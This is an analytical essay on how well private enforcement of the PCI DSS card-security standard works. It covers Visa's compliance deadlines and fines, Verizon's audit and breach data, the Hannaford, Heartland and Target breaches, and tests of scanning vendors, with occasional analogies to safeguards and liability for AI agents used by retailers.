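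Suppose a control costs $50,000 a year and reduces the yearly probability of a serious leak by five percentage points. A leak would cost the vendor $200,000, the retailer $600,000 and the customers $2 million. The control would prevent an expected loss of $140,000 a year, but the vendor and retailer would together save only $40,000 of that. However they divide their losses by contract, the control will cost them more than it saves them. If the law makes them compensate customers for a quarter of the harm, their saving rises to $65,000 and the control becomes worthwhile for them. The contract then only has to settle which of them installs it and who pays.

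California's rule against blaming an AI system for acting autonomously makes such compensation more likely, but customers must still notice the harm, prove its cause and decide that a claim is worth the trouble, and few people will sue over a $40 refund. Hadfield and Clark's objection to industry standards also applies here. They would let engineers decide how to stop a boiler from exploding, because everybody wants that result, but not settle disputed questions of fairness. Vendors, retailers and honest customers all want the agent to avoid sending money to thieves. But how many honest customers it may turn away to stop one fraud is a question of fairness, and the vendor and retailer can answer it without consulting customers.

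Some proposals for private oversight would weaken outsiders' claims. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that developers of the most advanced models could volunteer for certification by government-authorised private bodies. In return, they would be protected from negligence and similar claims when customers misuse their models. This could be a good exchange if the certifiers demanded safeguards that liability alone would not produce. But if both companies in the leak example were fully protected from customers' claims, their saving would fall back to $40,000, and they would install the control only if the certifier required it.

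Weil (2026), in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that letting developers choose and pay their certifiers creates a conflict of interest, and would require liability insurance instead. Connecticut's pilot scheme is a compromise. According to the same article, the state may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates will help companies in court but not fully protect them.

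### What the arguments leave open

These calculations depend on how much a control reduces the risk. If the controls in the merchant example lowered the probability of a breach only from 6% to 4%, they would prevent an expected loss of $100,000, which is exactly what they cost, and society would gain nothing by requiring them. The model also assumes that the merchant spends C on working controls. A merchant that could satisfy its bank with $20,000 of paperwork might avoid the fines without becoming harder to hack.

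Levitin's account and that of Epstein and Brown are both coherent but disagree about facts, so theory also can't show which is right. If the networks' charges fall mostly on merchants that neglected affordable precautions, the private rules are probably working as their defenders expect. If many of the charges fall on merchants that had taken every reasonable precaution, or on those with the least power to object, Levitin's explanation is more convincing.

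## How many merchants comply, according to assessors' data

Visa's *U.S. PCI DSS Compliance Status* (2015) reports that by mid-2015, 95% of the largest US merchants had shown that they complied with PCI DSS. The *2017 Payment Security Report* (2017) from Verizon, a telecommunications company that also audits card security, reports that only 48.4% of the organisations its assessors checked in 2015 had every control in place. Both figures can be right because Visa counted merchants that had passed their latest validation (the periodic act of showing compliance by questionnaire, scan or audit), while Verizon's assessors looked at organisations between validations. A merchant can stop reviewing its logs after passing one validation and still pass the next.

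### Visa's deadlines and fines

Visa (2008) reported that about 12% of the largest US merchants had validated their compliance with PCI DSS in March 2006, fifteen months after the card networks issued it. By December 2006 the share was 36%, and Visa announced a programme to raise it faster. The programme covered the acquirers of about 1,200 merchants in Levels 1 and 2, those with more than a million Visa transactions a year. Visa offered these acquirers up to $20 million in rewards for merchants that validated by 31 August 2007 and had not suffered a breach. It also set deadlines of 30 September 2007 for Level 1 and 31 December for Level 2. An acquirer would pay between $5,000 and $25,000 a month for each merchant that missed its deadline.

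Visa also penalized merchants through interchange, the fee that an acquirer pays the issuer on each purchase and passes on to the merchant. Large merchants can qualify for lower rates, but Digital Transactions' *Visa Sets Interchange Penalty Under PCI* reported that those that missed the deadline would move to the next more expensive tier. If the next tier cost an extra 0.1% of each purchase, a merchant taking $300 million a year in Visa payments would pay an extra $25,000 a month, as much as the highest fine. Unlike the fine, the extra interchange would grow in proportion to the merchant's sales.

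Visa published compliance rates every few months. The figures below come from its announcements and from coverage in Digital Transactions, eWeek and American Banker. Level 3 then consisted of online shops with 20,000 to a million Visa transactions a year.

| Date | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | 36% | 15% | Not reported |
| May 2007 | 35% | 26% | 51% |
| July 2007 | 40% | 33% | 52% |
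| September–October 2007 | 65% | 43% | Not reported |
| December 2007 | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| March 2008 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| September 2008 | 87% | 86% | 57% |

Compliance among Level 1 merchants rose by 25 percentage points in the last few months before their deadline. Level 2 compliance rose most between October 2007 and March 2008, around the Level 2 deadline and the start of monthly fines. Level 3 merchants had no deadline or fines, and their compliance rose six points in sixteen months.

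This contrast helps show whether the FTC or Visa did more to spread PCI DSS, which MacCarthy's account left open. The FTC could take action against online shops as well as large retailers, but the online shops' compliance rate hardly changed, so Visa's programme probably caused much of the rise in the top two levels. The comparison is imperfect because Level 3 started from a higher rate, and large retailers may have felt more threatened by the FTC, or by the breach that TJX disclosed in January 2007.

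It is also hard to tell which part of the programme worked, because Visa introduced the rewards, the fines and the interchange penalty together and, according to Digital Transactions, did not disclose how much it collected in fines after the deadlines. It had levied $4.6 million in fines in 2006, before the programme started.

### The merchants Visa left out

Schuman (2008), in *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing*, objected that Visa had inflated its compliance rates for December 2007. Slides from a Visa executive's talk suggested that Visa had left out 38 of 364 Level 1 merchants and 302 of 1,011 Level 2 merchants because it had extended their deadlines to late 2008. The remaining counts match those in Digital Transactions, which reported compliance rates of 77% for 326 Level 1 merchants and 62% for 709 Level 2 merchants. If none of the omitted merchants had validated their compliance,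 the rates for all merchants were about 69% and 43%.

The extensions went to merchants whose growing sales had moved them into a higher level during 2007. Visa had announced this exception before the final figures came in, telling its members in August that the original deadlines applied only to merchants identified before 2007.

Visa's method made compliance look more common than it was, but the omissions explain little of the increase. *Retailers Not Exactly Where Visa Wants Them to Be* (Schuman, 2007) reported that Visa counted 327 merchants in Level 1 and 730 in Level 2 in July 2007. Those totals are almost the same as December's, so the number of validated merchants rose from about 131 to 251 in Level 1 and from about 241 to 440 in Level 2.

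It is less certain that all of them complied. Network Computing's *PCI And The Circle Of Blame* cited a survey of 174 retailers by the analyst firm Retail Systems Research, which put compliance at 46% among large retailers and 50% among midsize ones. The firm sorted retailers by revenue and Visa sorted them by transactions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But only 40% of the retailers surveyed had searched all their systems for customers' card data, so the rest could not be sure they were protecting all of it.

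More than 99% of large and midsize merchants had nevertheless assured Visa that they kept no security codes, PINs or other prohibited data. Mark Rasch, a former head of the US Justice Department's high-tech crimes unit, told Schuman that merchants who give such assurances are like people who believe all their doors at home are locked until somebody finds one open.

Steve Rowen of Retail Systems Research suspected that Visa had reasons to report high compliance rates, which made the standard look successful and might keep the federal government from stepping in. Any private enforcer that publishes its own results has a similar incentive. Still, according to Schuman, Visa was the only network publishing compliance rates.

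The rates for the top two levels then stopped rising. They reached 95% and 93% in 2009, according to Digital Transactions, and Visa reported the same figures in 2015.

### Verizon's interim checks

Verizon's assessors examine an organisation some months before its annual audit and write a draft report. Full compliance is the share of organisations with every applicable control in place at this interim check, and the control gap is the share of individual controls that are missing. Nearly all the organisations had passed an earlier validation, so most failures mean a control had lapsed. The figures up to 2014 come from the 2017 report and the later ones from Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*.

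| Year | Full compliance | Control gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 11.1% | 14.4% |
| 2013 | 20.0% | 6.4% |
| 2014 | 37.1% | 7.4% |
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

An organisation that fails the interim check still has time to repair its controls before the annual audit. The networks' contracts impose no fine for failing the interim check, and they reward year-round compliance mainly by reducing charges after a breach. A contract that requires only one audit a year can therefore produce both a high validation rate and frequent lapses between audits.

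The series does not describe merchants in general. Verizon's percentages for 2016 are consistent with a sample of 139 organisations, of which about 66 were financial companies and 31 were IT service companies. Only about 41 were retailers or hospitality businesses, and fewer than half of those were fully compliant. Verizon also uses only reports by professional assessors, so the data exclude small shops that fill in a questionnaire instead.

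The later samples were smaller. Verizon reports how many requirements its 2022 and 2023 data cover (15,680 and 29,120), not how many organisations, but its percentages fit about 34 organisations in 2022 and 63 in 2023. On those numbers, 32.4% is eleven organisations and 14.3% is nine. Even if Verizon had drawn both samples at random, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 19% to 49% in 2022 and from 8% to 25% in 2023.

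Verizon acknowledges that the samples weren't random. It does not know what share of the world's assessments it covers and warns that "bias undoubtedly exists". It considers its results for 2021 unreliable because the pandemic reduced the number of reports.

The data sources also changed. The 2017 report used only assessments by Verizon's own staff, while the 2020 edition added data from five outside contributors, according to Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020). Some of the fall from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019 may therefore reflect a different mix of organisations. Verizon blamed the fall on business leaders who lacked a long-term security strategy, but it has a commercial interest in that explanation because it sells advice on the subject.

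Verizon offers another explanation for the low result in 2023, which is that companies were busy preparing for version 4.0 of the standard. Later data could test this, but Verizon appears to have published no edition since 2024.

### What one missing control does to the figures

Full compliance is an all-or-nothing measure, and the standard in force in 2023 had 252 control requirements. If a firm must have n controls in place, and each is in place a share p of the time independently of the others, the probability that all of them are in place on a given day is

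P = pⁿ

With 250 controls that each work 99.5% of the time, a firm's chance of passing all of them is 0.995²⁵⁰, or about 29%. Most firms would fail the check even though the average firm lacked little more than one control. Small changes in reliability can greatly change the share of firms that pass, which would be 78% if each control worked 99.9% of the time and only 8% at 99%.

Verizon's results for 2016 do not fit this arithmetic, which shows that a low compliance rate need not mean widespread neglect. The control gap that year was 5.8%. If the missing controls had been spread independently across all the organisations, almost none would have passed, yet 55.4% did. The other 44.6% lacked 13.0% of their controls on average, or about 33 on a list of 250, which is far too many to be occasional slips.

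Full compliance fell from 55.4% of organisations in 2016 to 14.3% in 2023, while the share of missing controls also fell, from 5.8% to 4.5%. Many more organisations failed in 2023, but typically by a smaller margin. Dividing the 4.5% control gap by the 85.7% of organisations that failed gives an average of about 5.3% of controls missing at each, or 13 out of 250. The fall in full compliance therefore doesn't by itself show that security collapsed.

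Neither measure weights controls by importance, so a missing signature on a policy counts the same as a missing security update. Some of the common failures in 2023 were serious. At 38.5% of organisations, assessors could not confirm that vulnerability scans were taking place. The requirement to install security updates on time was failed by 24.6%, and 27.7% had no adequate inventory of the systems they were supposed to protect.

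90.5% of organisations met every requirement for encrypting card data sent over public networks, but only 47.6% met every requirement for regular security testing. Encryption mostly keeps working once somebody has set it up, while scans and updates depend on people repeating the work. Similarly, for AI agents, a refund cap built into the payment system stays there until someone changes it, but adversarial testing needs repeating. A buyer who relies on a yearly certificate should expect the testing to lapse first.

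Assessors also have some discretion over what counts as full compliance. If an organisation has a legitimate technical or business reason why it cannot meet a requirement as written, they can accept an alternative measure, called a compensating control. About a third of the fully compliant organisations in 2016 would have failed without one.

### A misleading comparison with public law

In *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, Park and Hastings (2025) attribute the standard's poor results to weak enforcement. They give PCI DSS a "success rate" of 32%, compared with 92% for HIPAA, the US law on health data; 87% for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law; and 70% for NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity. Park and Hastings calculated these rates in three different ways, so the rates are not comparable and are not strong evidence that public law enforces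 security better than contracts do.

The 32% is Verizon's full compliance figure for 2022, so it probably rests on eleven organisations out of 34. For HIPAA and the GDPR, Park and Hastings had no comparable measure of compliance and used the number of penalties instead:

Success rate = 1 − 10,000 × (penalty cases ÷ organisations covered)

In 2022 there were 22 HIPAA penalty cases among an estimated 2.5 to 3 million organisations. The formula converts these figures into a success rate of 91% to 93%, and Park and Hastings use the midpoint. The formula's multiplier of 10,000 has no connection with how many organisations comply. A multiplier of 1,000 would raise HIPAA's score above 99%, while 100,000 would lower it to between 12% and 27% and the GDPR's to about minus 34%.

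Regulators also score better under the formula when they punish fewer offenders. If the HIPAA authorities had brought 44 cases instead of 22, the law's success rate would have fallen to between 82% and 85%. A regulator that never penalised anyone would score 100%. The scores therefore cannot show that stronger enforcement leads to better compliance.

Park and Hastings' 70% figure for NIS2 is a projection that 19 of the 27 EU member states would have written the directive into national law by the end of 2025. Only eight had done so by May of that year. Neither number measures how many companies had installed the required safeguards.

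Park and Hastings do cite a more direct test of conduct under the GDPR. The software company Talend found that 30% of organisations in 2018, and 42% in 2019, could answer a person's request for their data within the one-month legal limit. Park and Hastings set these results aside because the law was new. Talend tested a single duty, so its results aren't equivalent to Verizon's either, but they are no evidence that a public law with very large fines quickly produces near-universal compliance.

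Park and Hastings take $100,000 a month as the maximum penalty for breaking PCI DSS and calculate that a company the size of Meta would pay at most $1.2 million a year, compared with $5.4 billion under the GDPR. The difference in scale is real, but the calculation omits the networks' post-breach charges.

Park and Hastings's criticism of acquirers doesn't depend on any of these numbers. An acquirer polices merchants that are also its customers, and a merchant that faces heavy penalties may take its fees to another bank. The acquirer's own liability to the network does little to offset this, since the acquirer can pass much of the cost on to the merchant. Park and Hastings recommend an independent authority to monitor merchants and publish violations. An online marketplace that earned a commission on every AI agent it sold would have the same conflict of interest if it also had to expel unsafe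 vendors.

Visa's 2007 programme suggests that a network can overcome this conflict by tracking merchants and charging the acquirer for each one that misses the deadline. Visa did this for about a thousand large merchants, but there were also around six million small ones.

### Small merchants

Level 4 merchants, the smallest, handled about a third of Visa's US transactions in 2007. Schuman reported that Visa described their compliance only as "low". They accounted for about 80% of data breaches but less than 5% of the stolen card numbers, so a network trying to protect the most cards had good reason to start with large retailers.

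Visa did not require small merchants to prove compliance, because collecting data from so many businesses would have been difficult. Digital Transactions' 2008 *More Big Merchants Comply, But PCI Likely Still Foreign to Small Fry* reported that even several acquirers could not say what share of their own merchants complied. One payments executive, who asked to remain anonymous, guessed that fewer than 10% had validated compliance, and Visa offered no figure to check that guess against.

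By 2015, Visa had raised its description of compliance among about five million small merchants to "moderate," but it still gave no percentage. Compliance was lower among merchants whose card payments ran through other business software than among those using stand-alone terminals. Visa told American Banker, in *Payment-Service Providers Improve PCI Compliance*, that small merchants' compliance was difficult to measure because they validate with their acquirers.

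Acquirers' own impressions are the best remaining source. More than a decade after the standard appeared, the security company ControlScan and the Merchant Acquirers Committee, a trade organisation, gathered 115 responses from acquirers and other companies that sign up merchants. Digital Transactions' *Survey Results Show a Surprising Slowdown in Merchant Compliance* reports that 62% of respondents said compliance among their small and midsize merchants had risen, compared with three-quarters a year earlier. The question covered only the direction of change, so an acquirer whose compliance rate rose from 20% to 25% would have counted among the 62%.

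About two-thirds of the respondents who reported lower compliance said merchants had validated once but had not done so again. Some merchants didn't know they had to repeat the process, and others didn't want to. Respondents also thought the questionnaires had become too complex for many small businesses. Nearly half were already working with the software companies that connect merchants' payment systems, partly to spare merchants some of this work. Small businesses that buy AI agents are likely to need similar help, since a shop that struggles with a security questionnaire is unlikely to check a vendor's safeguards every year.

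## Whether compliant merchants are breached less often

A merchant that follows PCI DSS may gain little if the controls don't keep thieves out. Verizon both investigates card breaches and audits card security, so it can compare firms that lost card data with firms whose compliance it has assessed. Security Magazine reported that in Verizon's first comparison, in 2010, breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant than Verizon's clients.

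### Verizon's comparison

In 2016, breached firms were on average 42 percentage points less compliant than the clients Verizon had assessed. The gap was widest, at 86 points, for logging and monitoring, a requirement that only 6% of breached firms met. The breached firms did one point better than the clients on encrypting card data sent over public networks.

These percentages probably describe only sixteen breached firms. All twelve are rounded multiples of one sixteenth, so the 6% would be a single firm. By the same reasoning, the percentages in Verizon's *2018 Payment Security Report* (2018) describe nine firms breached in 2017. The table gives the share of each group that met five of the requirements. The clients' figures for 2016 are calculated from the yearly changes in the 2018 report.

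| Requirement | Breached firms, 2016 | Clients, 2016 | Breached firms, 2017 | Clients, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging and monitoring | 6% | 83.5% | 11.1% | 73.0% |
| Restricting access to card data | 31% | 93.5% | 55.6% | 88.5% |
| Regular security testing | 56% | 71.9% | 33.3% | 68.0% |
| Physical access | 81% | 84.9% | 100% | 82.8% |
| Security policy | 44% | 77.7% | 77.8% | 69.7% |

Small samples can't explain such a large difference in logging. If one firm in sixteen passed, the true rate among similar firms could plausibly be as high as 30%, which is still far below the clients' rate. Verizon's breach investigations from 2010 to 2016 give a combined rate of only 8%. Other results are much less stable. In 2016, 88% of breached firms met the requirement that covers factory passwords and settings, compared with 13% over all seven years.

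The published gaps also seem to mix two measures. For logging, the breached firms' 6% and the 86-point gap imply a figure of 92% for Verizon's clients, but only 83.5% of clients fully met the requirement. Verizon may have used the average share of controls its clients had in place, which is a more generous measure. For the breached firms, it counted some "partial yes" answers as passes. Counting only clients that met the whole requirement reduces the gap from 86 points to about 77 for logging and from 30 to 16 for security testing.

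### Differences between the two groups

The breached firms were mostly small, whereas many of Verizon's assessments were for Fortune 500 companies and large multinationals. About 43% of the breached firms had 11 to 100 employees, and another 21% had 101 to 1,000.

The two groups also differed in their mix of industries. Financial companies made up 47.5% of the clients assessed in 2016 but suffered only 11.5% of the breaches Verizon investigated between 2010 and 2016, according to Verizon (2019). IT service companies accounted for 22.3% of clients and 2.7% of breaches. Retailers accounted for 14.4% of clients but, as Appliance Retailer (2019) reported, 41.2% of breaches.

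Such differences can produce a large gap even if a control has no effect. Suppose that among 1,000 large firms, 80% keep proper logs and 1% of all the firms are breached, while among 10,000 small firms, 10% keep proper logs and 3% of all the firms are breached. Suppose also that logging makes no difference to the risk within either group. The victims would then be ten large firms, eight of them with proper logs, and 300 small firms, 30 of them with proper logs. Only 12% of the victims would have proper logs. An auditor who compared that figure with the 80% among its large clients would find a gap of 68 points and might credit logging with preventing breaches.

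All of Verizon's clients had passed an earlier validation, while most of the breached firms had no attestation (a formal statement of compliance). The audits may have made the clients safer, or firms that already took security seriously may have been more likely to pay for an audit, and Verizon's figures are consistent with both explanations.

None of Verizon's clients appears among the breached firms. Verizon says this is because no client had reported a card breach after one of its assessments. Visa now bars investigators from cases involving merchants they have recent ties to, so Verizon would not investigate most such breaches anyway.

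The lack of reported breaches among Verizon's clients is also weak evidence that full compliance reduces breaches. At the 2016 interim check, 44.6% of the clients had at least one control missing, and those clients had reported no breaches either. Clients with lapsed controls apparently did no worse than the rest, although the group may have been too small to reveal a difference.

Verizon collected the two sets of data differently. An assessor examines each control in detail, while a forensic investigator makes a broad judgment about each of the twelve groups of requirements and looks only for failures. Verizon thinks the investigators' brief inspections miss some faults and so make breached firms look more compliant than they were.

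Hindsight could have the opposite effect, because an investigator who knows that thieves got in will follow their route and find whatever was weak along it. Physical security and encryption on public networks seldom appear as problems in these investigations, according to Andi Baritchi of the accounting firm KPMG, who contributed an appendix to the 2018 report. Breached firms may be good at both, or investigators may have little reason to examine them when the thieves came in another way. An intruder may also have disabled the logging that the investigator later finds missing.

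Baritchi compares the breached firms to aircraft shot down in the Second World War. The mathematician Abraham Wald advised the US military to reinforce the places where returning planes had few bullet holes, because planes hit there had probably crashed. Wald could not examine the crashed planes, but Baritchi argues that forensic reports let the card industry examine the breached firms directly. However, Wald's reasoning assumed that bullets struck all parts of a plane evenly. Verizon's comparison needs a similar assumption, and it is implausible that thieves attack small online shops and multinational banks in much the same way.

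The methods thieves use give a better reason to expect some benefit from the controls. In 2010, Verizon attributed 21% of attacks to default or easily guessed passwords and 24% to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a website expects ordinary text. PCI DSS covers both. A thief can't log in with a factory password that the merchant has changed, whatever the merchant's size. Particular controls therefore probably prevent particular attacks, but this doesn't show how many breaches the whole standard prevents.

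### No compliant victim in twelve years

Verizon also makes the much bolder claim that none of the card breaches it had investigated in twelve years involved a firm that was fully compliant at the time. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) counts nearly 300 investigations between 2010 and 2016 alone. An executive repeated the claim and concluded "Compliance works!" in Verizon's *Payment security compliance declines* (2019).

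How impressive this record is depends on how many comparable firms were fully compliant. Let c be that share and n the number of breaches. If compliance had no effect, the probability of finding no compliant victim would be

P = (1 − c)ⁿ

| Share of comparable firms fully compliant | Chance of no compliant victim in 10 breaches | Chance in 300 breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | Less than 0.001% |
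| 5% | 60% | Less than 0.001% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 74% |

Ten breaches would therefore be weak evidence if full compliance were rare. With 300 breaches, coincidence is a reasonable explanation only if well under 1% of comparable firms were fully compliant. Among Verizon's clients, the fully compliant share ranged from 11.1% to 55.4% between 2012 and 2016, but those clients were larger and had all passed an audit.

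Among small firms that aren't audited, the share that is fully compliant could be tiny. If a firm needs 250 controls and each works 97% of the time, independently of the others, all 250 will work at once only about 0.05% of the time. Even if compliance did nothing to prevent breaches, there would then be an 86% chance that none of 300 breached firms was compliant. Lapses tend to cluster in the same firms, so the true share is probably higher, but nobody can calculate it from Verizon's figures.

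If full compliance was common, a record of no fully compliant victims among 300 is almost too good to believe. Suppose 30% of comparable firms were fully compliant. Compliance would have to prevent about 98% of the breaches those firms would otherwise suffer to give even a 5% chance of that record. A list of basic controls is unlikely to work that well against professional criminals. Verizon itself describes controls that satisfy the standard without being effective, such as antivirus software that misses much of the malware in circulation and firewalls whose better filters go unused.

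Part of the explanation may therefore be how investigators decide whether a victim was compliant. Three companies that validated their compliance and were also breached show why this matters.

### Hannaford, Heartland and Target

Hackers installed malicious software on servers at every store of Hannaford, a US supermarket chain. The software copied data from the magnetic stripes on cards as customers paid. On 27 February 2008, Hannaford learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), the record of a March 2009 hearing. Hannaford received its certificate of compliance the next day.

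The intruders were already inside Hannaford's systems at the time of the audit, so a later lapse can't explain this case. The assessor may have overlooked a missing control, or Hannaford may have met every requirement and still failed to stop the attack. Bob Russo, general manager of the PCI Security Standards Council, told the hearing that validation reflects the information a firm shares with its assessor and how the assessor interprets it. A certificate therefore doesn't mean that anyone searched every server for intruders.

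Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for merchants, had also complied with the card industry's rules before its breach, according to a Forbes report summarised in ATM Marketplace's *House says Visa, MasterCard are to blame for security hacks, card compromises* (2009). By the time of the House hearing, Visa had removed Heartland and another breached processor, RBS WorldPay, from its public list of compliant service providers. Both could return after revalidating their compliance. Visa did not penalise merchants that kept using them, but it started the process of recovering some of the issuers' losses.

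Michael Jones, the chief information officer of the craft retailer Michaels, told the hearing it had been suggested that the thieves behind the Heartland breach read card numbers as they travelled unencrypted through the payment system. PCI DSS required encryption on public networks but not on private ones. Michaels had asked for three years to send encrypted card numbers to its bank, without success. If that is what happened at Heartland, the thieves exploited a practice that the standard allowed, although other requirements, such as scanning for malicious software, might still have exposed them.

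The discount chain Target received its compliance certificate from the assessor Trustwave on 20 September 2013, according to written answers its chief financial officer, Mulligan, gave to senators. The US Justice Department alerted the company to suspicious card activity 83 days later, on 12 December. On 15 December, Target confirmed that criminals had installed malicious software on its payment network (Mulligan, 2014). The breach exposed 40 million credit and debit card accounts, according to LinuxSecurity's *Inside Target Corp. Days After 2013 Breach*.

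Target believed that the intruders first got in using a heating and air-conditioning contractor's credentials. They then reached the cash registers, where their software appeared to capture card data before Target's system encrypted it. Encrypting the data inside the card reader could have made it useless to them. A retailer runs a similar risk if it gives an AI vendor access to its order and payment systems, because thieves could obtain the vendor's credentials.

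Digital Transactions described Target as joining a growing list of retailers and processors that had reported a breach less than a year after passing their latest annual inspection.

### The snapshot defence

Visa told the 2009 hearing that only a few companies had suffered a breach after validating their compliance. It had reviewed each case itself and concluded that gaps in the company's controls were major contributors. It said it knew of no breach at an organisation that had fully implemented the standard and kept to it.

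Russo defended the standard in the same way, comparing validation to a snapshot and real compliance to a feature film in which every frame has to be right. A firm can be compliant on the day its assessor writes the report and fall out of compliance soon afterwards, for example by postponing a security update or installing untested software.

Verizon's interim checks support this defence. Nearly half the clients assessed in 2016 had fallen out of compliance within nine months of validation, so we would expect some certified firms to be non-compliant when they were breached. In 2013, only 20% of clients were fully compliant at the interim check. At that rate, there would be a 51% chance that three breached companies with certification all had a control missing, even if compliance had no effect on the risk of a breach.

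Critics can reply that this reasoning makes the standard impossible to refute, because any gap that investigators find after a breach shows that the company wasn't compliant after all. If every successful attack counts as a failure of compliance, no compliant firm can ever be a victim. Verizon comes close to assuming this conclusion in its 2017 report, which argues that when a compliant organisation suffers a card breach, "some controls must have failed".

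The charge of circularity is only partly fair. Verizon accepts elsewhere that thieves could get past a compliant firm's defences, and says such a case would make a fascinating study. Investigators can also find faults that don't depend on hindsight, such as a security update the firm should have installed months earlier. But there are so many requirements that investigators have a good chance of finding a fault at almost any firm, whether or not it helped the thieves.

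Financial incentives add to the problem. Mastercard can reduce or cancel its post-breach charges if the merchant was compliant at the time of the breach, so banks seeking compensation benefit from a finding of non-compliance. Visa's removal of Heartland from its public list of compliant companies shows the same difficulty. If a network removes companies after a breach, those that remain will look safe even if the original certificates were worthless.

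The Council has not promised that compliance guarantees security. Russo told the hearing that perfect security doesn't exist, and in PCI SSC's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018) its technology chief, Troy Leach, warned against treating compliance as the end goal. These warnings are sensible, but the claim that no compliant firm has ever suffered a breach encourages merchants to expect almost complete protection.

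### What a fairer test would need

A fairer test would use several methods missing from Verizon's comparison. It would record each firm's compliance before any breach occurred. Researchers could then compare later breaches among firms of similar size in the same industry. They could also follow the same firms for several years to see whether breaches became more common when controls lapsed. An insurer could contribute its claims records if it had checked its customers' controls when it sold the policies.

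Such a study would have to be large. If 2% of non-compliant firms suffered a breach each year and compliance halved that risk to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Verizon's sample for 2016 probably consisted of 139 clients. A single retailer is even less able to learn from its own breaches whether its controls work.

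Even a well-designed comparison of firms would not show how much of the protection comes from the contracts, because merchants have their own reasons to avoid a breach and some would have bought better security anyway. Jones, who criticised PCI DSS as costly and confusing, told the House hearing that card data was safer than before the standard, but also thought the data would probably have become safer without it.

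Buyers of AI agents can reduce uncertainty about whether a safeguard was working when something went wrong. A contract could require the payment system to record which spending cap was active for each refund and whether an employee approved the payment. If a fraudster then obtained $5,000 through an agent with a $200 cap, the records would show whether someone had switched off the cap or the fraudster had split the money into 25 smaller refunds. In the second case, the vendor would have complied with the contract and the buyer would know that the safeguard itself needed changing. The records would have to be kept where neither the vendor nor an intruder could alter them.

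## Tests of scanners and auditors, and the charge of compliance theatre

For a small shop, the quarterly remote scan is often the only outside check of its PCI DSS compliance. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how much these scans catch by building an insecure online shop and asking scanning services to certify it.

### A shop that should have failed

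The shop ran on OpenCart, free software that real merchants use. It had customer accounts, a shopping cart and a checkout but took no real payments. The researchers planted 35 flaws in it. Six involved data stored inside the shop's systems, such as card security codes in its database, and no remote scan can detect these. The other 29 were within the scope of a scan, and the rules require a merchant to fix 26 of those to pass.

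Six services, priced from $59 a quarter to $2,995 a year, first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers then fixed only what each service required and ordered another scan, until the shop passed. A merchant could keep any remaining flaw and still hold that service's certificate.

| Service | Price | Approved by the Council? | Flaws found, out of 29 | Found, but no repair demanded | Flaws left on the certified site |
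|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 0 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 3 | 15 |
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 7 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 7 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 7 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 4 | 25 |

All six scanning services certified a shop with serious flaws. Scanner 2 was the strictest, but the shop it passed still had seven flaws that the rules require a merchant to fix. One was a login page that sent passwords unencrypted, and none of the services reported it. Two others left the customer and administrator login forms open to SQL injection.

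Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 4 runs on Scanner 1's system and gave the same results for about a sixth of the price, while the $250 service left three fewer flaws than the $2,995 one. Merchants can't easily learn this, because some vendors' terms forbid customers from publishing test results. Rahaman and colleagues withheld the services' names for that reason.

Some of the failures were technical. The shop's logs recorded between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests per scan, so the services were clearly looking for flaws such as SQL injection. The researchers also ran four general-purpose web scanners for comparison, and these missed most of the same flaws.

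Technical difficulty doesn't explain the other failures. All six services noticed that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which should mean automatic failure, but only Scanners 2 and 5 required the shop to fix it. The other four listed the problem as minor and still issued a certificate.

This difference probably explains a discrepancy in the paper. According to its abstract, none of the six services fully complied with the Council's scanning guidelines, but according to the body, five did not. Scanner 2 required a repair for every flaw it found, so it complied if only ignoring a known flaw counts as a violation, but not if missing a flaw also counts.

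The results cover only a small part of the market. Scanners 3 and 6 lacked the Council's approval, so their results aren't evidence of how well it vets vendors. Scanners 1 and 4 share a system, so the evidence on approved vendors comes from three systems, though 97 vendors had approval at the time. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers chose vendors that looked reputable and affordable. They tested the scans under PCI DSS 3.2.1, which version 4.0 has since replaced.

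The experiment did not include on-site audits. Researchers can study these only if a company agrees to take part, and the networks require them mainly of large merchants. An on-site assessor can inspect a database and interview staff, and so might have found the six storage flaws.

### Flaws on live websites

Rahaman and colleagues then wrote a scanner and ran it on 1,203 live websites that take card payments. It made 17 of the 29 checks, leaving out any that might disrupt a working site. It found that 1,031 sites (86%) had at least one flaw that should have caused a failed scan, and that 520 had two or more. Such flaws appeared on 82% of the most popular sites in the sample and 95% of the least popular.

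The most common flaw, found on 760 sites, was loading a script from another company's server without checking whether anyone had altered it. An altered script can steal card numbers, but the tool looked for this flaw on each site's main page, where customers may never type a card number.

If the script flaw didn't count, the failure rate would drop to somewhere between 43% and 66%. At least 520 sites would still fail, because they had two or more flaws and so would have at least one left. At least 240 would pass, because 760 sites had the script flaw and only 520 had more than one flaw.

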